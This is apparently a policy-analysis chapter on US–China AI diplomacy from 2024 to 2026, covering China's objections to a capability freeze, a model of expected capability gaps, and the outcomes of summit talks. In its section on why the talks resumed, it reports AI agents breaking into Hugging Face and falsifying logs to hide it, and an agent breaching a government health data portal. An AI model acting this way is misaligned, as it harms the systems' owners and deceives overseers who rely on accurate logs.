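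The objection to dependence is clearest in the dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip. American rules of January 2026 allow sales to China if the US government gets a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. By May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. No chips had arrived, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The Fudan researchers say that the testing raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting the terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply chains.

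This is a problem for American proposals to offer China conditional relief from export controls. China objects to the conditions as well as the controls, and a chip supply that Washington could stop in a dispute would leave it as dependent as before. China would probably value permanent access much more, but the United States could then no longer threaten to withdraw the chips if China cheated.

Published model weights avoid this problem because nobody can recall them. China has made them part of its offer to poorer countries. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi promised an open-source AI community for the group's members. He had earlier announced, in Shanghai, 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries over five years.

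These offers could create a different kind of dependence. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Those countries could keep the models they had downloaded, but they would still need newer versions, and often cloud services to run them.

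Critics who raise the third objection can cite American officials. According to Fudan University, Bessent said that Washington would build American practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". China wants the United Nations to be the main forum. In a July 2026 position paper, it asserted every country's right to choose its own path in AI and opposed technological monopolies, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). It also proposed a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models. In September, Ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that developing countries should have a greater voice and that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

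China has also founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It has 29 founding signatories, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). Schaefer thinks it may attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules made in institutions they did not build. But China proposed and hosts the organisation, so some of these countries may end up with the same complaint about Beijing.

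Developing countries share only some of China's objections. The BRICS leaders, including those of India and Brazil, declared in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that global AI governance should meet the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South. At a May 2026 meeting with representatives from over 50 countries, Fu likewise called for everyone to share equally in AI's benefits, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. Most of these countries have no company near the frontier that a cap on the largest training runs would hold back. They might even gain if existing models became cheaper while the cap lasted. They have more reason to care about access and a say in the rules, whereas China also has a position in the race to protect.

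The United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power, so the two could agree on most of what an effective limit requires by themselves. That might satisfy China, but every other state would then face rules written by two countries instead of one. Beijing has kept both the bilateral and UN routes open. On 28 September, Guo called talks with Washington an "important pathway" while also asking for a central UN role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

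The fourth objection is distrust. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, recounts telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Some in China also suspect that American requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technology.

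Verification could address the fear of cheating if inspectors examined American laboratories as closely as Chinese ones. But Friedman's criticism of Plan A implies that verification would not help a government whose main complaint is being left behind.

Beall's account suggests which objections matter most to the people he met. They complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting chips remotely, and then about American blacklists of Chinese companies, all of which concern access to technology. Beall is only one American, and he favours tighter controls, but his account fits China's refusal in 2024 to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in September 2026 what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

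### The expected gap matters more than today's gap

A freeze sets a trailing state back only if the gap would otherwise have narrowed, whatever the gap's size today. Suppose a state is six months behind and a freeze would keep it there. If it expects to be three months behind in two years without the freeze, the freeze would leave it three months further behind. If it expects to be twelve months behind, the freeze would leave it six months closer to the leader.

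Most governments would be unsure. Suppose the state thinks the gap will become either three months or twelve, and each month of delay is equally bad. With a probability c of catching up to three months, it expects a gap of

3c + 12(1 − c) = 12 − 9c months.

The expected gap is more than six months whenever c, the state's confidence of catching up, is below two thirds, so a state that is 60 percent confident should still accept the freeze. If a twelve-month gap would be decisive, and so counts as 24 months, the state should refuse only if it is more than about 86 percent confident. As in the veil argument, the freeze is insurance against falling hopelessly behind.

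The leader makes the same calculation in reverse. Leaving aside any shared danger, the two governments' forecasts determine who wants a freeze at six months:

| | United States expects a 3-month gap | United States expects a 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| China expects a 3-month gap | Only the United States wants it | Neither wants it |
| China expects a 12-month gap | Both want it | Only China wants it |

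American officials' statements seem to place the United States in the right-hand column. Bessent has described China as "substantially behind", and Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

The evidence on China's gap with the United States is mixed. Fudan's researchers cite Stanford University's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. They also report that Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. But American private investment in AI was about 23 times as large as China's, and that gap was still widening. The Arena figure also predates Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, and users' preferences are a poor measure of a model's ability to break into computer networks.

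People who build Chinese models have sometimes been less confident about China's prospects than the newspapers. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20 percent. The gap could still narrow without a Chinese company taking the lead. Public statements by Chinese officials are a poor guide to what their government expects, because a government that expected to fall behind would have good reason to hide it before negotiating.

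A state that expects to fall further behind may still not want a freeze if it thinks it can change the trend. A researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School finds that export controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China, because Chinese companies took them to mean that they had either lost or must build their own technology. Many chose to build it. China's interest in a freeze therefore depends on the gap it expects to remain after its best effort to catch up.

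The two governments are probably closest to the case in which neither has a competitive reason to want a freeze, because each has grounds to hope that its relative position will improve.

### What a shared danger settles

The usual reply to all these objections is that safety limits benefit everyone. As Xue Lan said at the Capitol, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." An AI system that escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon would harm people in the trailing state too, even if the rules that might have stopped it were unfair.

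The reply is right about the danger, but it does not settle who should bear the burden of avoiding it. Suppose the United States leads China by six months, and both governments consider the danger of racing as bad as losing eight months to their rival. A freeze would remove that danger and hold the gap at six months. If both expect the gap to grow to twelve months without a freeze, the United States gives up six months of additional lead, for a net gain of two months. China avoids both the danger and falling six months further behind, so it gains fourteen. If both instead expect the gap to shrink to three months, the United States gains eleven months and China only five, because the freeze preserves three months of lead that the United States would have lost. The total gain is sixteen months in both cases, but its division depends on how the gap is expected to change.

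If the United States and China thought avoiding the danger was worth only four months of lead, one of them might refuse to sign. With an expected gap of twelve months, the United States would lose two months by signing and China would gain ten. China could then offer a side payment. If the gap was expected to shrink, both would gain, but China only slightly, so it would have a good case for asking for chips or research in return. Climate negotiators have argued over a similar question since the 1990s. Nearly every government accepts that warming is a common problem, but richer and poorer countries still dispute who should cut emissions and who should pay.

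Being closer to the frontier may make a government take the danger more seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina, says Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. She thinks they have paid it more attention as their models have approached the frontier, but leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cautions that he may not mean the same thing by that phrase as Western safety researchers do.

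If Lu is right, China would lose more expected progress from a freeze as it catches up, which would make it less willing to accept limits. But it would also have more dangerous systems of its own to worry about, which would make it more willing. Tighter chip controls might reverse both effects, giving Beijing more to gain from a freeze while making the danger seem more like an American problem.

In September 2026, however, the clearest official refusal to slow down came from the United States, the leading state. At the Security Council meeting where Fu attacked "digital hegemony", the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also rejected new structures of global governance. Beijing therefore had no offer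 of a freeze from the US government, only proposals from American companies and researchers.

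## US–China AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since May 2024 and agreed on a few modest steps, but they have not negotiated over a freeze. The size of the power gap between the two countries during these talks depends on the measure.

### How far behind is China?

The estimates cited so far, including Scher and colleagues' and McGuire's, put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap in chips looks much wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in the recent talks, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

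| Measure | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time between comparable models | China is 6 to 8 months behind | Ignores models that companies keep to themselves |
| Users' preferences on Arena, March 2026 | The best American model is 2.7 percent ahead | Poor guide to hard tasks such as hacking |
| Computing power | The United States has about 10 times as much | Ignores how well each side uses its chips |
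| Making AI chips | China is "many years behind" | One official's impression |

A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the best American model scores 10 points more than the best Chinese one, and American models gained 15 points over the past year, China is eight months behind. If they gained 30 points, the same difference is four months. Measured in months, China can therefore seem to fall back or catch up when the difference in ability has not changed.

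Many of the best-known Chinese models have published weights, so comparisons often set them against closed American models. The lag between the two shows how soon anyone can download an ability that American companies first sold or withheld. It is a good measure of the danger from terrorists and criminals, but a worse one of the gap between the two states. For example, a Chinese model might come out seven months after its American equivalent. If the American company tested its model for four months before release and the Chinese company tested for one, the Chinese company was ten months behind.

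General scores can also hide a large lead in one skill. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release because of its hacking ability. That ability might barely affect a ranking based on which chatbot people prefer.

The tenfold advantage in computing power comes from Forethought's figures for the start of Plan A. That advantage alone would put China about 20 months behind if compute doubled every six months. Chinese models are much closer than that, probably because their developers learn a lot from American ones and can rent chips abroad.

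The trend in the gap is harder to establish. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead on Arena at 9.3 percent in January 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025, so the lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026 was slightly wider than a year earlier. The gap in general ability probably narrowed sharply during 2024 and then stopped narrowing, while the gap in hacking ability may have grown.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

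On 14 May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, which President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold the previous November. Tarun Chhabra and a State Department official led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

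When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Biden and Xi gave up little by making this commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, and a leader has strong reasons, even without an agreement, not to let a machine start a nuclear war. They also did not set up a way to verify the commitment.

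The United States and China cooperated little over the next year and a half. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and the two countries fought a trade war for much of that year. In October they negotiated a truce. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025), Bessent outlined a deal before the leaders met in which China would delay tighter controls on rare earths and resume buying American soybeans, and the United States would retreat from its steepest tariffs. Officials said very little about Xi's other big demand, easier access to advanced chips.

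### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two governments already described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, which would be a step toward the kind of joint guardianship found in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Guo talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention non-state actors.

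AI next came up on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for talks mainly about economic disputes, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the two sides considered sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

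Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, with AI seventh. The two governments would set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold its next exchange in November and establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

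The White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, gives nearly the same account. It uses the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Because the two texts match closely, the dialogue and the channel are the best-documented results of the 2026 talks.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a working channel would first require each government to have a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such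 as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

McGuire, who wants a much longer American lead before serious negotiations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks on AI cooperation harder. He still saw some use in a dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

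### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent described his expectations for the next summit to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Each side would share its best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

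Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The new rule covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, a route that the House of Representatives had voted to close in January. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* describes the measures as interim. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, though Bessent said it had ordered few.

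China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi nevertheless broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November.

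The two leaders met the next day. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention military AI or any new rules for the technology.

Bessent announced the most specific result on American television on 20 November. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted eight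 days after the interview that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is therefore less well established than the nuclear commitment of 2024, which both governments put in writing.

The evidence for an agreement on "guardrails" is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) bases its headline on an interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The article also says that the leaders agreed to maintain the trade truce, but Reuters reported that its fate was still undecided.

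KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump repeated the general idea at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no terms or dates. Without any Chinese confirmation, his words are poor evidence of an agreement, though they are good evidence of what he wanted people to think he had agreed.

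It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting or consisted only of the leaders' own conversation. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did talk about AI. But neither the Chinese account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session at which officials compared testing methods or settled how the incident channel would work.

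Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the trade truce, both unresolved after Shenzhen, will probably take up much of that meeting.

### What the two sides gave up

Sorting the results by what they cost each government makes the pattern fairly clear.

| Meeting | Result | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Communication | Separate accounts from both governments |
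| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Shared practice | Both governments, in writing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for a dialogue | Communication | Officials on both sides |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Communication | Both governments, in writing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military AI decisions | Shared practice | Bessent only |
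| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Undefined | Trump only |

Exchanging testing methods would be another shared practice, but in November Bessent said only that he expected it. None of the results of the talks limits how capable either country's AI may become. American chip controls were the strongest limit on capability in these two years, and Washington tightened them without China's consent three days before the Shenzhen summit.

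The military understanding could require both governments to give up useful military capabilities if they took Bessent's first phrase literally. A human would then have to take part in every military decision that involved AI, which would rule out a drone that chose its own target. The United States is unlikely to mean this, because on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Bessent's second phrase covers only major military actions, which neither president would want to delegate to AI anyway.

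Even a commander who formally approves every strike may not be making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, officers under the pressure of war could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. He also said the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. The side with the faster system would lose the most from a rule that slowed commanders down enough to think, and neither side could easily check whether the other was following it.

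### Why the talks resumed

A narrowing gap does not explain the timing of the talks well. On Arena, China caught up most between January 2024 and February 2025, when the Geneva talks lapsed. The leaders agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview had made the American lead look larger. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that the United States was "leading in AI by a lot".

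Chan thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks. If so, a lead can make the leading state more willing to discuss AI without making the trailing state concede anything. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump's confidence has not made him willing to accept much restraint, because he fears losing first place. He long insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead, which is why he was reluctant to add guardrails in September. After Shenzhen, he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins, and said he would accept "reasonable" regulation only if it did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. McGuire's observation about China suggests that Beijing thinks it can still catch up. Neither government therefore has much reason to accept a limit on capability.

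American leverage, the explanation that supporters of chip controls would prefer, has limited support. After the November rule, Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. That pressure may have given Xi a reason to be friendly in Shenzhen, but the governments had agreed on the dialogue and the channel before the rule existed. Earlier controls had led China to refuse talks on AI safety in 2024, and its few orders for the H200 suggest that Washington could not gain much by offering chips. China has also made no visible concession on AI.

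The accidents of 2026 fit the content of the talks better. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing would persuade the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack, a problem that an incident channel directly addresses.

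These accidents cannot explain why the leaders had already agreed in May to talk. Fear of what hackers might do with Mythos is a better explanation, since Bessent was worrying about non-state actors that month. By November, American voters had also turned against unlimited growth in data centres, and technology outages had led Trump to replace his cyber director. These pressures may explain why he began talking about guardrails. Bessent meanwhile blamed China for the danger, but the Hugging Face attack disproves his claim that any AI attack "comes from these, the Chinese models".

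The trade truce probably did most to make the meetings possible. Bessent and He Lifeng, who discussed AI in New York, were also responsible for tariffs, and three summits in seven months gave both presidents a reason to look for agreements they could announce. A dialogue on AI was easy to agree to and sounded important. Relations had also improved when Biden and Xi met in California, shortly before the Geneva talks of 2024. But the truce cannot be the whole explanation, because it was more than six months old when the leaders agreed to the dialogue. Fear of hackers and accidents also gave officials something specific to discuss.

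It is hard to be sure from one pair of states how much the power gap affected the talks. Between the Lima and Beijing meetings, the United States changed presidents, started and suspended a trade war, and produced models that frightened its own officials. Any of these might have mattered more than the gap. The record contains no public offer of a capability limit by either government, so we cannot tell from it whether a smaller or larger American lead would have led the other government to accept one. Agreement on a hotline is also very little evidence about the prospects for a pause.

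The truce is due to expire in January 2027, which may help to separate two of the explanations. If it collapses and both governments keep the incident channel open, fear of AI accidents was probably a separate reason for the channel. If Beijing closes the channel to protest against chip controls, the channel depended on the trade relationship. China has cut off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan.
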